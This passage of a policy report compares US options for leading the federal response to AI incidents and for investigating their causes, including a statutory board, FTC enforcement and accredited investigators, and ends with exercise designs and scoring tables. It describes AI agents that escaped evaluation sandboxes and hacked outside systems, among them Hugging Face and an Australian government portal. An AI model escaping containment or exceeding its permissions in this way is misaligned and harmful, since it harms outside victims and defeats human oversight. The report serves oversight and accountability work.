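The strongest objection to a White House unit is political. The White House has publicly fought with one leading developer and depends on others for its AI plans. If AI agents belonging to a company the president dislikes and a company he favours escaped in the same week, people would suspect that the unit had treated the two companies differently, even if it hadn't. The unit would also have no technicians, so it would add a layer above the agencies that do the work.

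A new unit may not be needed, because the Cyber Response Group already exists in the White House to settle disputes between agencies. The case for a new unit depends on it doing this faster. An exercise could test that by giving the same agencies two similar AI incidents, one under the Cyber Response Group and one under the new unit, and timing how long they take to agree on who deals with the developer. If the new unit is no faster, it has no clear advantage over a revised charter for the existing group.

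### Option E: a new agency created by statute

Congress could create an agency whose main job is responding to AI incidents. It could have a duty desk, its own engineers and legal powers to obtain logs, inspect systems and order a shutdown. Unlike CISA under option B, it would not have to defend the AI industry, and Congress could by law give its head more protection from dismissal than CAISI's director has now.

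Support for creating a new agency is mostly indirect. In August, five Democratic senators criticised the administration's handling of new models and argued that deciding case by case would not be enough (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). They wrote that a predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework", and asked which officials decide on releases, exports and continued deployment, and what roles Commerce, CAISI, the NSA, CISA and NIST play (U.S. Senate, 2026). If five senators have to ask, a developer dealing with an incident is unlikely to know. But a statute could give the job to an existing agency instead of a new one.

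The December hearing left the same choice open. Two House Oversight subcommittees held it under the title *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (House Oversight Committee, 2026), which refers to "AI-enabled" incidents, although much of the argument was about hacks that no person had ordered. Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, argued that companies able to build such models must also be responsible for securing the systems that run them. Johnson described one way to do this, the draft SAFE AI Act from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and disclose how far they have automated their own research, with civil penalties for violations. Like the other leading bills, it would put the regulator inside Commerce.

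On the Republican side, the subcommittee chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, suggested that private organisations may need to lead on stronger safeguards. Neil Chilson wanted the FTC to use its existing powers first but, according to White, saw room for "a clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks" if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe. That is closer to the Democrats' position than one would expect from the rest of the hearing. Both sides could accept a legal duty on developers and still disagree about who should enforce it or lead the response to an incident.

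The main weakness of creating a new AI agency is the time it would take. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a similar need for specialists, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. Congress would first have to pass a law creating the AI agency, and its current bills on the subject are about to lapse. More hearings are planned, including the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* on 10 December, which will cover the country's readiness for a major AI incident. Until the new agency opened, existing agencies would have to respond to incidents while some of their best people might be applying to work there.

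That competition for staff is also the best test of a new agency, which is worth its cost only if it increases the number of people in government who understand these systems. Two years after the law passes, the agency should have filled at least 80 percent of its technical posts, with no more than a quarter of those people coming from CISA, CAISI or the NSA. If most of them come from those three, Congress will have spent years and a large budget on transferring experts the government already employed.

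## Options for who investigates the cause

Once an AI incident is under control, someone has to find out what caused it. At present the developer usually decides who investigates and what they can see. The agency that leads the response would be a poor choice to investigate instead, because its own mistakes may be among the causes. The National Transportation Safety Board and the Chemical Safety Board have dealt with the same problems for decades when investigating transport and chemical accidents.

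### What an investigator needs

An investigator mainly needs logs that show what each agent read, wrote and did through its tools, what traffic crossed the network, which alerts went off and how staff responded. The investigator should also choose which dates the logs cover, since the causes may precede the damage by weeks.

The exact version of the model also matters, as do its instructions, tools and safeguards. Developers change their models often, and a company that has just shut down a dangerous model may want to delete it. The company should have to keep an unchanged copy offline.

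With that copy, an AI investigator can run the event again, which an air crash investigator can't do. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, the investigator would repeat the task hundreds of times, count the escapes, and then change one condition at a time. For example, Johnson reported that Neil Chilson and evaluators such as METR have blamed this year's hacks partly on companies that deliberately lowered their guardrails during tests. Repeating the July test with the guardrails on would show how much of the behaviour was due to lowering them. This takes a lot of computing power and a better sandbox than the one that failed.

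Investigators also have to interview staff, because logs don't record why people made their decisions. OpenAI's records show that on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, but may not show who could have overruled them or whether anyone would have got into trouble for stopping a test.

Arnold and Llerena list further questions about the July breach, including whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, whether any harm was continuing, and when and with what safeguards OpenAI would restart the model. The last question has to be answered before a final report is ready. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after finding the package server compromised, which suggests an investigator should be able to publish urgent advice within days.

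Finally, the investigator has to keep some things secret. It may learn how a company trains its unreleased models, how to exploit an unrepaired software flaw, or how to get a model to help with a pathogen. It could give the full findings to whoever has to fix the problem and publish a version without the dangerous details. Aviation law similarly lets investigators publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the recording.

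### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles and pipelines. It began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent through a 1974 law, partly so that it could criticise the department's regulators.

The president appoints the NTSB's five board members to five-year terms, with Senate confirmation. No more than three can come from one party, and the law lets a president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. That protection is weaker in practice, since President Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The NTSB has about 400 staff and a budget of roughly $140 million a year.

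A major investigation usually goes like this:

1. A team travels to the site, often within hours, and secures the wreckage and recorders.
2. The board names "parties", organisations whose technical knowledge it needs, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union.
3. It publishes a preliminary report after about 30 days, with facts but no cause. It can issue urgent recommendations at any time.
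4. Investigators run tests and interview witnesses, using subpoenas if they have to.
5. Staff write the analysis without the parties, who may submit their own view of the cause.
6. The members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, typically one to two years after the accident.

The party system gives the board experts it could not afford to employ. It also brings in companies that expect to be sued, while its rules exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone representing the victims. The board can punish a party that misbehaves. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information gathered in an open investigation after a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters. An AI board could give party status to the developer, the cloud provider and whoever was affected. It would still need its own engineers, because often only the developer would understand the model.

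The law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, but they can use the factual material its investigators collect. The ban also doesn't cover prosecutions. An engineer who had switched off a monitor would therefore be somewhat safer talking to the board than to the police, but not fully protected.

If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds signs that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes priority over the NTSB. Congress wrote this rule in 2000, after the investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. The FBI looked for a bomb or missile for 16 months before announcing that it had found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB, which investigated alongside it throughout, concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded. An AI incident like the July breach could easily follow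 the same course, so whoever investigates the cause should keep collecting evidence while the FBI investigates.

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its advice. About a year after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board made 74 findings and 50 recommendations in its final report (NTSB, 2026). The next month its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called a House bill responding to the recommendations "watered-down" (The Independent, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*, 2026). By late March the bill's sponsors had met the board, taken its technical advice and revised the text. The public criticism evidently worked, although the board's long record and the 67 deaths helped.

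### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents at places such as refineries and factories. Congress created it in 1990, but it did not start work until 1998. Like the NTSB, it has subpoena power but cannot issue fines or regulations, and its conclusions cannot be used as evidence in damages suits. It has far less money than the NTSB, with about $14 million a year and a few dozen staff in recent years.

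The Chemical Safety Board has often been slow. Its final report on the June 2019 explosion at a Philadelphia refinery came out in October 2022. For much of that time, four of the board's five seats were vacant. By 2022 it had a backlog of 17 investigations, which took more than a year to clear.

Companies can also use the courts to delay an investigation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply with subpoenas from the Chemical Safety Board, arguing that the accident was outside the board's jurisdiction. An appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the last volumes of its report appeared in 2016. An AI developer could delay an AI board in the same way if Congress didn't clearly define which incidents the board can investigate.

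President Trump's first-term budgets proposed abolishing the Chemical Safety Board, but Congress kept funding it. His administration proposed closing it again in 2025. Having its own statute protected the board from a sudden dismissal like the one that emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board, but staff may still leave if they expect the agency to close.

### Four options

| | Legal basis | Access to evidence | Independence | Could start |
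|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restored Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive Order 14028, still in force | Voluntary | Weak, since the government can dismiss every member | Within months |
| 2. AI incident board | A new act of Congress | Subpoenas | Strong on paper, with fixed terms and Senate confirmation | Probably two years after Congress acts |
| 3. Enforcement agencies | Existing consumer protection law | Compulsory demands for documents and testimony | Strong towards developers, weaker towards the president | Already under way |
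| 4. Accredited outside investigators | Contracts now, a licensing law later | Whatever the contract or licence provides | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Now by contract, or about a year after a law |

### Option 1: a restored Cyber Safety Review Board

The Secretary of Homeland Security could appoint new members to the old board, including people who have trained or tested frontier models. Most such people have worked for a leading developer or depend on one for access, so many would have to recuse themselves from any one case. The temporary voting members Greene proposes would therefore matter even more for AI cases than for ordinary hacking cases.

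The government would also have to widen the board's charter, which covers only significant cyber incidents.

The bipartisan bill that DiMolfetta described would write a cyber and AI review board into law. It would also keep the board inside CISA, the arrangement that made companies nervous during the Salt Typhoon review.

The old board could not compel anyone to cooperate, and an AI developer facing lawsuits and 15 attorneys general has more reason to refuse than Microsoft had in 2023. Greene expects that a board would rarely have to use a limited power to compel cooperation, because companies would cooperate once they knew it existed. That is plausible, but a restored board would not start with that power.

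Supporters of this option should predict that the first developer whose agents harm an outsider will give the board full logs for the dates the board chooses within 30 days of its request. If the developer refuses or supplies logs only for the dates it prefers, voluntary access is not enough.

### Option 2: an AI incident board created by statute

The most detailed proposal is the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 24 September 2026. As Johnson describes it, the bill would create a board much like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with five Senate-confirmed members serving five-year terms and at most three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, and its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would work separately from regulators and would not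 assign legal fault.

The board would also study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Studying near misses would be valuable because OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face.

The bill's scope is too narrow. The board would review agent-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and lawyers could argue for months about whether Hugging Face counts. Johnson also reports that in June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. An American board should be able to investigate an American developer in that case, but the portal was neither a US federal system nor, in the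 usual sense, US infrastructure. The bill would probably also exclude a case in which a hospital agent stops a ventilator without hacking anything.

In other respects the scope may be too wide. Markey's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes hacks "assisted by" AI, which could include a lot of ordinary crime. A better test would be whether a frontier system's own behaviour contributed to serious harm, or nearly did, wherever the victim was.

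Several related proposals would not create an investigator:

- A July bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but as part of a scheme for testing frontier models before their release.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would send developers' reports to the Commerce Department, according to Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.
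- Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports, probably at NIST, that would also give whistleblowers somewhere to go.

Each could supply a board with cases or expertise. Congress has shown some interest in such boards in other fields. AIP's *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026) lists a House bill from March that would create a board to investigate certain major disasters. Members of a new House caucus on AI safety could sponsor a similar bill for AI. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after incidents. These briefings would be useful but would not replace a board with subpoena power and engineers.

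A statutory board should be able to find causes that a developer's own inquiry misses. If its first three reports contain no important cause that the developers hadn't already published, the board is not worth the money.

### Option 3: investigation by enforcement agencies

When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates unfair or deceptive practices, it can demand documents and sworn testimony, and a court can enforce the demand. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the FTC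 had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC can get evidence now, while a new board could not do so for years. But the FTC has to show that a company misled people or treated them unfairly, which is different from explaining why an agent left its sandbox. A developer might have told the truth, taken ordinary precautions and still missed something every other developer needs to know. Witnesses will also be guarded, because the FTC may penalise the company for what it finds. The FTC keeps most of what it collects confidential, so it may not publish the technical lessons.

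The FTC's power to conduct studies under section 6(b) of its founding law would suit the task better. The agency can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything, then publish a report that leaves out trade secrets. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their investors about their partnerships, and it published the results a year later. A similar study of escaped agents could compare developers' sandboxes and monitoring, much as the Cyber Safety Review Board compared Microsoft with its rivals. The FTC would have to borrow people who understand the models, most likely from CAISI.

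The Federal Trade Commission's independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. He might have to investigate a company while asking its chief executive for voluntary promises.

If enforcement can replace a cause investigation, the FTC should publish an account of at least one incident by the end of 2027, with enough detail for another developer to change its tests. A settlement or an investigation closed without a public report would not meet that standard.

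### Option 4: accredited investigators whom developers pay

Private experts could investigate under public rules. The idea draws on several bills that would make developers hire outside auditors. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI certify "independent verification organizations" to audit compliance with the bill's transparency rules, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, explains that the bill would require annual audits of developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

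The SAFE AI Act may do something similar. One of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, described it as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in November and could yet add a duty to investigate incidents. At the December hearing Morgan Plummer also asked Congress to give independent evaluators the access they need to check safeguards.

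An annual auditor checks whether a company followed its safety framework, while someone investigating the cause of an incident may find that the company followed the framework perfectly and the framework was wrong. The same organisations could do both jobs, and Arnold and Llerena think third-party auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after a breach like the one in July. This option could also grow quickly, because private firms can pay AI engineers far more than the government can.

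An investigator who depends on developers for work has a reason to be lenient with them. Accreditation could stop a developer from limiting what investigators examine, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. It could guarantee investigators the right to choose the dates, see the full logs, interview staff and publish without the company's approval. Congress could also have developers pay into a common fund and have CAISI pick an investigator that had not recently worked for the company involved.

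Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors too, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a public body to oversee those auditors. Accredited AI investigators would need public oversight from the start. They would also lack the power to compel answers from a cloud provider or former employee who had no contract with them.

At least one of the first five reports by accredited investigators should include a significant finding that the developer disputes. If none does, that would suggest the investigators are siding with developers to protect future contracts.

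### Whether there are enough incidents, and enough alike

A standing board might have too little to do, or face cases so different that experience with one would not help with the next. The first concern was more plausible before this summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a dozen events in the second half of 2026, not counting those at Google and Meta or any that went unnoticed. Most did little damage, but events that reveal a new weakness without doing much harm are often the better ones to investigate.

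The board may still have quiet years. Greene warns against looking for a case just to appear active, and points out that NTSB staff spend the time between accidents tracking old recommendations, analysing trends and teaching safety. AI investigators could also use quiet periods to build test environments and practise reproducing known failures, which would save weeks when a serious case arose.

The stronger objection to having one board for AI incidents is that the incidents vary widely, and an expert on escaped hacking agents may know nothing about pathogens or ventilators. Older boards face the same problem. The NTSB investigates both derailed trains and ruptured pipelines by keeping a core of investigators and adding specialists for each case. AI incidents have at least as much in common as those accidents do, since nearly all of them require investigators to read agent logs, preserve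 a model and run it again.

The pace of AI development is a more serious difficulty. If a board takes 18 months, as the NTSB often does, developers will have replaced the model long before the report appears. OpenAI published its own technical report five weeks after disclosing the July breach. A public investigator could not establish the full cause that quickly, but it could publish the facts after 30 days and correct the developer's account while people were still relying on it. Its later findings would still be useful where the cause lay in the company rather than the model, as with the decision to continue OpenAI's test after the June alert, which a newer model would not have changed.

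A board the size of the Chemical Safety Board, with a few dozen permanent staff and money to hire specialists, could handle two or three major cases a year. Congress could enlarge it if the cases kept coming. Starting with 400 people, the size of the NTSB, would take scarce engineers away from the agencies that have to stop the next incident.

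## How to test and compare the options

So far, each option has a test that fits only that option. To rank the options, a legislator or auditor needs the same few measurements for all of them, ideally with a past case to compare against.

### Six measures

| Measure | When the clock stops, or what counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hours from detection to federal notice | A federal agency knows that an incident has happened | Hugging Face: at most about 120. OpenAI: about 580 from its alert of 27 June, or a day or two from 20 July |
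| 2. Hours until the agencies have one lead | They agree on who deals with the developer | SolarWinds: about 72 from public disclosure to the announcement of the three PPD-41 leads. July breach: no announcement |
| 3. Share of test incidents with exactly one lead for each task | Every task has one agency, not none or two | None of the four test incidents under today's rules |
| 4. Hours to obtain the developer's logs | Investigators hold the logs for the dates they chose | No completed case. House members asked OpenAI on 10 August, and its reply three weeks later did not include them |
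| 5. Days to a public cause report | An independent body publishes its findings | Microsoft review: 235 from assignment to publication |
| 6. Share of recommendations carried out after a year | Someone other than the recipient has checked the change | No one-year figure from the Cyber Safety Review Board's three reviews |

Since a company that detects nothing never starts the first clock, auditors should also record the time from the first harm to its detection.

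The third measure also needs a finer count, because "none of four" leaves out the tasks that already have a clear lead. The response to each incident can be split into five tasks: receiving the report, helping the victims, dealing with the developer, looking for an offender and finding the cause. That makes 20 assignments across the four incidents. Today's rules give exactly one federal lead for eight of them, namely helping the victims and looking for an offender in each incident. A leadership option could raise the count to 16 at most, because the other four assignments depend on who investigates the cause.

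The result of the fifth measure depends heavily on the starting date. CNAS counts from the Microsoft breach itself, in May 2023, and gets just under a year. A developer's own report shouldn't count as the end point, however quick or good it is.

### What earlier exercises found

CISA held the first federal exercise with companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). The FBI, the NSA and OpenAI took part. According to CNAS, this exercise and a second one that September directly informed a CISA playbook on sharing AI security information voluntarily. However, outsiders can't use the June scenario as a baseline because CISA kept the details private, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*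 (2024) described as standard practice.

The most relevant published exercise since then is about rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario at RAND, a research organisation. Players acted as cabinet-level officials after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible until the second half, set a week later, when they learned that AI agents had acted on their own and were spreading worldwide.

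Almost everything the players wanted to do depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they could not do both. They found some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also concluded that the United States had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the affected systems. This supports assigning the first tasks by harm rather than by cause.

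The evidence from the four runs is limited because only six of the 39 players in the first three were current or former officials. The rest were analysts. In the fourth run, all the players were current or former officials.

European officials had trouble at an earlier stage. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France handled a simulated crisis in which criminals exploited a state-backed model. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Both problems would appear in the second and fourth measures.

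Other recent exercises tested something else:

- On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its role in the breach, members of two House committees defended US transport against an AI agent playing China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent kept moving to whatever they had left unprotected. It was a state attack, so the players never had to work out whether anyone was behind it.
- The Army's 2026 exercise with technology executives concerned cyber defence, and left the Army considering more autonomy for defensive agents, according to Breaking Defense.
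- A RAND exercise on AI and biological risk, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, describe, led to proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning.
- AI companies rehearse too. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, found that their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress now, so as to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe.

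None of these exercises is known to have tested the same incident under two different divisions of federal responsibility. Choosing between the options requires that comparison.

### A one-day exercise

CISA is legally required to test the national cyber response plan through exercises, according to its draft update of the plan. CNAS wants CISA to lead regular AI exercises, with technical help from CAISI. But CISA would deal with the developer under two of the leadership options, so it shouldn't also judge the exercises. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could choose the incidents to simulate, time the responses and publish the results.

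Two teams of about 16 people would take part. Each would have duty officers from the FBI, CISA, CAISI, the NSA, the intelligence director's office and the two sector departments, plus a White House official to settle disputes. The rest would play the affected party, a state emergency office and the developer. The developer's role needs a real engineer and a real lawyer. The exercise would use duty officers because they would answer the phone in a real incident, although senior officials would be easier to recruit for a day.

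Each day compares one option with today's rules. The first team handles the intrusion and the theft under today's rules, then the disruption and the release under the option. The second team handles the same incidents with the rules swapped, so every incident is played under both sets of rules and nobody sees the same one twice. A round lasts 72 minutes, and each minute represents an hour.

| | At the start | Hour 24 | Hour 48 |
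|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | A company reports an intruder that behaves like an AI agent | A second victim appears; a developer has odd traffic in a test but sees no connection | Stolen passwords identify the developer, which says wrongly that every copy is off |
| The theft | A developer reports a large, unexplained transfer of data | The files were a frontier model's weights, and the developer asks for silence | A water utility reports an attack that the model could have carried out |
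| The disruption | Hospital equipment stops, with no sign of an intruder | An AI agent gave the command, within its written permissions | Two more hospitals use the agent, and its suppliers blame each other |
| The release | Doctors in one city report an unusual infection | Police find a suspect's conversations with a model | The developer finds other users who asked for the same advice |

Developers could help make the details of the exercise realistic. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a paper on a method for tracing how a system's controls can fail, suggests that companies share their failure scenarios with government for use in exercises. The organisers should also slip in an ordinary ransomware attack, because players who expect every incident to involve AI will call CAISI sooner than they would at work.

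One observer follows each of the five tasks and notes who did it, when, and what information they were missing. At hours 24 and 48, each player writes down which agency leads each task, without consulting anyone. This is a better check on the third measure than reading the rules, because designating a lead agency does little if half the players can't name it.

The organisers can use the same day to test the investigation options. In the intrusion scenario, they include a decisive fact for investigators to find, which is that staff dismissed an alert two weeks before the damage. After the last round, four investigators each request the developer's logs using the powers of a different option, and the lawyer answers as a company's lawyer would. Each request should come from a different person so that nobody already knows where to look. Observers record which requests turn up the alert.

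The organisers should publish what counts as failure before the day. An option does badly if:

- the team takes at least as long as under today's rules to settle who deals with the developer in the intrusion or the disruption
- fewer than four in five players name the same lead for any task that the option assigns
- help reaches the victims later than it does under today's rules
- the team succeeds only by using staff or powers that the agency would not have.

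A poor result in one exercise may reflect a weak team, so the organisers should repeat the exercise with different people before rejecting an option. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues for shared exercise criteria. Using them here would let Congress compare exercises held months apart.

Exercises like this miss a lot. Players receive every clue on a sheet of paper, whereas OpenAI's staff had warnings in July and didn't understand what they meant. A company also risks nothing by handing over imaginary logs. The simulated hours are useful for comparing two sets of rules, but not for predicting how long a real response would take. A one-day exercise also can't show whether a cause report would be any good or whether anyone would act on it, so the last two measures have to come from real cases.

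*Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) argues that checklists and response plans are not enough without realistic practice. An unannounced drill could make practice more realistic. With the company's consent, CISA could call a developer early on a Saturday, ask for the logs of a harmless test event and measure how long they take to arrive. NIST, NSA and CISA already advise developers to practise reporting and to open a channel for reports from outsiders, so the drill could also check whether an outsider's call reaches an engineer.

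### Scoring the leadership options

The scores below run from 0 to 5, each with a reason. They are judgements made for this report, not measurements, and results from the exercise should replace them.

| | One clear lead | Access to the developer | Staff | Ready within a year | Lasting and even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Annex to PPD-41 | 4: names CISA, but someone must suspect AI | 2: no new powers | 3: people already in post, though CISA is short of them | 4: weeks to sign, months to practise | 3: easy to revoke, but PPD-41 has lasted ten years |
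| B. AI as a sector | 2: other departments may contest CISA's role | 2: better contacts, no new powers | 2: a new team at a depleted agency | 3: about a year to organise | 3: fairly durable, but CISA would also defend the industry |
| C. CAISI as lead | 3: clear only once the cause is known | 3: good contacts, all voluntary | 1: a small budget and no response team | 2: has to recruit first | 2: unstable leadership, and may judge its own tests |
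| D. White House unit | 4: can settle disputes at once | 3: companies take its calls, but it can't compel them | 1: no technicians | 4: the Super Intelligence Force already exists | 1: may favour the president's allies |
| E. New agency | 4: set by law, though it must still share cases with the FBI | 5: assumes Congress grants access to logs and shutdown orders | 2: recruits from the same small pool | 0: two years or more | 4: a statute can protect its head |

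Suppose the five columns carry weights of 25, 25, 20, 20 and 10. Multiplying each score by its weight, adding the results and dividing by five gives a total out of 100. The annex's total is (4 × 25 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 20 + 4 × 20 + 3 × 10) ÷ 5 = 64.

Someone who thinks voluntary cooperation has failed might prefer weights of 20, 40, 15, 10 and 15, while someone who expects a serious incident soon might choose 25, 10, 25, 35 and 5. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

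| | First weights | Powers matter most | Speed matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Annex to PPD-41 | 64 | 58 | 70 |
| B. AI as a sector | 46 | 45 | 48 |
| C. CAISI as lead | 46 | 49 | 42 |
| D. White House unit | 57 | 54 | 60 |
| E. New agency | 61 | 74 | 44 |

Changing one score by a point can move a total by five, so the annex and the new agency are effectively tied under the first weights. The new agency wins easily if powers matter most but falls to fourth if speed does. The annex stays ahead of the other three options under each set of weights, although its lead over the White House unit is small when powers matter most. No choice of weights could put AI as a sector ahead of the annex, because the annex scores at least as well in every column.

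Exercises could weaken the annex's position. If they showed that FBI agents and CISA technicians rarely realise they should call CAISI, the annex's first score might drop from 4 to 2. Its total under the first weights would then be 54, behind both the new agency and the White House unit.

More money would help CAISI, but probably not enough. CNAS' $59 million plan would give it 100 people, including 20 general evaluators and AI scientists, 10 cyber experts and 10 liaison staff. The plan budgets for no incident responders. Raising CAISI's staff score to 3 would bring its first total to 54.

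### Scoring the investigation options

These scores are also this report's judgement.

| | Access to evidence | Independence | Staff and expertise | Ready within a year | Publishes lessons and follows them up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restored Cyber Safety Review Board | 2: voluntary, and a developer facing lawsuits may refuse | 2: criticised Microsoft, but the government can dismiss every member | 2: part-time, with few AI experts free of conflicts | 4: the order creating it is still in force | 4: published three reviews, one of which led to new rules |
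| 2. AI incident board | 4: subpoenas, which companies can fight in court | 4: fixed terms, though presidents may test them | 3: full-time engineers, if Congress pays for them | 0: about two years after a law | 4: public reports would be its main job |
| 3. Enforcement agencies | 4: compulsory demands, already in use | 2: independent of developers, less so of the president | 1: has to borrow people who understand the models | 5: already under way | 1: keeps most evidence confidential |
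| 4. Accredited investigators | 3: guaranteed by licence, but only from the developer | 1: the developer pays | 4: private firms can hire AI engineers | 3: contracts now, licences later | 2: can publish, but nobody has to act |

The first set of weights, 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, puts evidence ahead of independence because even an independent investigator can't do much without evidence. The second set, 25, 15, 20, 35 and 5, favours options that can start quickly. The third, 20, 20, 25, 5 and 30, suits a legislator who mainly wants other developers to learn from each incident.

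| | First weights | Quick start | Lessons for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restored Cyber Safety Review Board | 50 | 56 | 54 |
| 2. AI incident board | 64 | 48 | 71 |
| 3. Enforcement agencies | 55 | 66 | 40 |
| 4. Accredited investigators | 52 | 57 | 51 |

The statutory board ranks first unless a quick start matters most. In that case, the enforcement agencies rank first and the statutory board ranks last. The agencies rank last when the aim is to spread lessons, because they investigate quickly but publish little that other developers can learn from. The restored board and the accredited investigators are too close to separate under any of the three sets of priorities.

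CNAS also favours a board with subpoena power and full-time members. It would add liability protections to encourage companies to cooperate, which might reduce the court fights that keep the statutory board's first score at 4.

### Two common errors

Scoring legal powers without staffing is the easiest way to get a misleading result. If we remove the "staff" and "ready" columns from the leadership table and keep the other weights in proportion, the new agency beats the annex by 88 to 60, even though it would have nobody to send to inspect a developer's servers. Similarly, the Chemical Safety Board had subpoena power throughout the years when four of its five seats were vacant. Auditors should ask for the number of filled posts and the names on this weekend's duty list, not the number of posts that a law authorises.

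The other common mistake is counting reports instead of changes. Receiving 500 incident reports shows only that companies submit them. Even a completed repair may fail, as when OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days of its July repair. The sixth measure should therefore count a recommendation as carried out only after someone has tried to reproduce the original failure and the new safeguards have prevented it.
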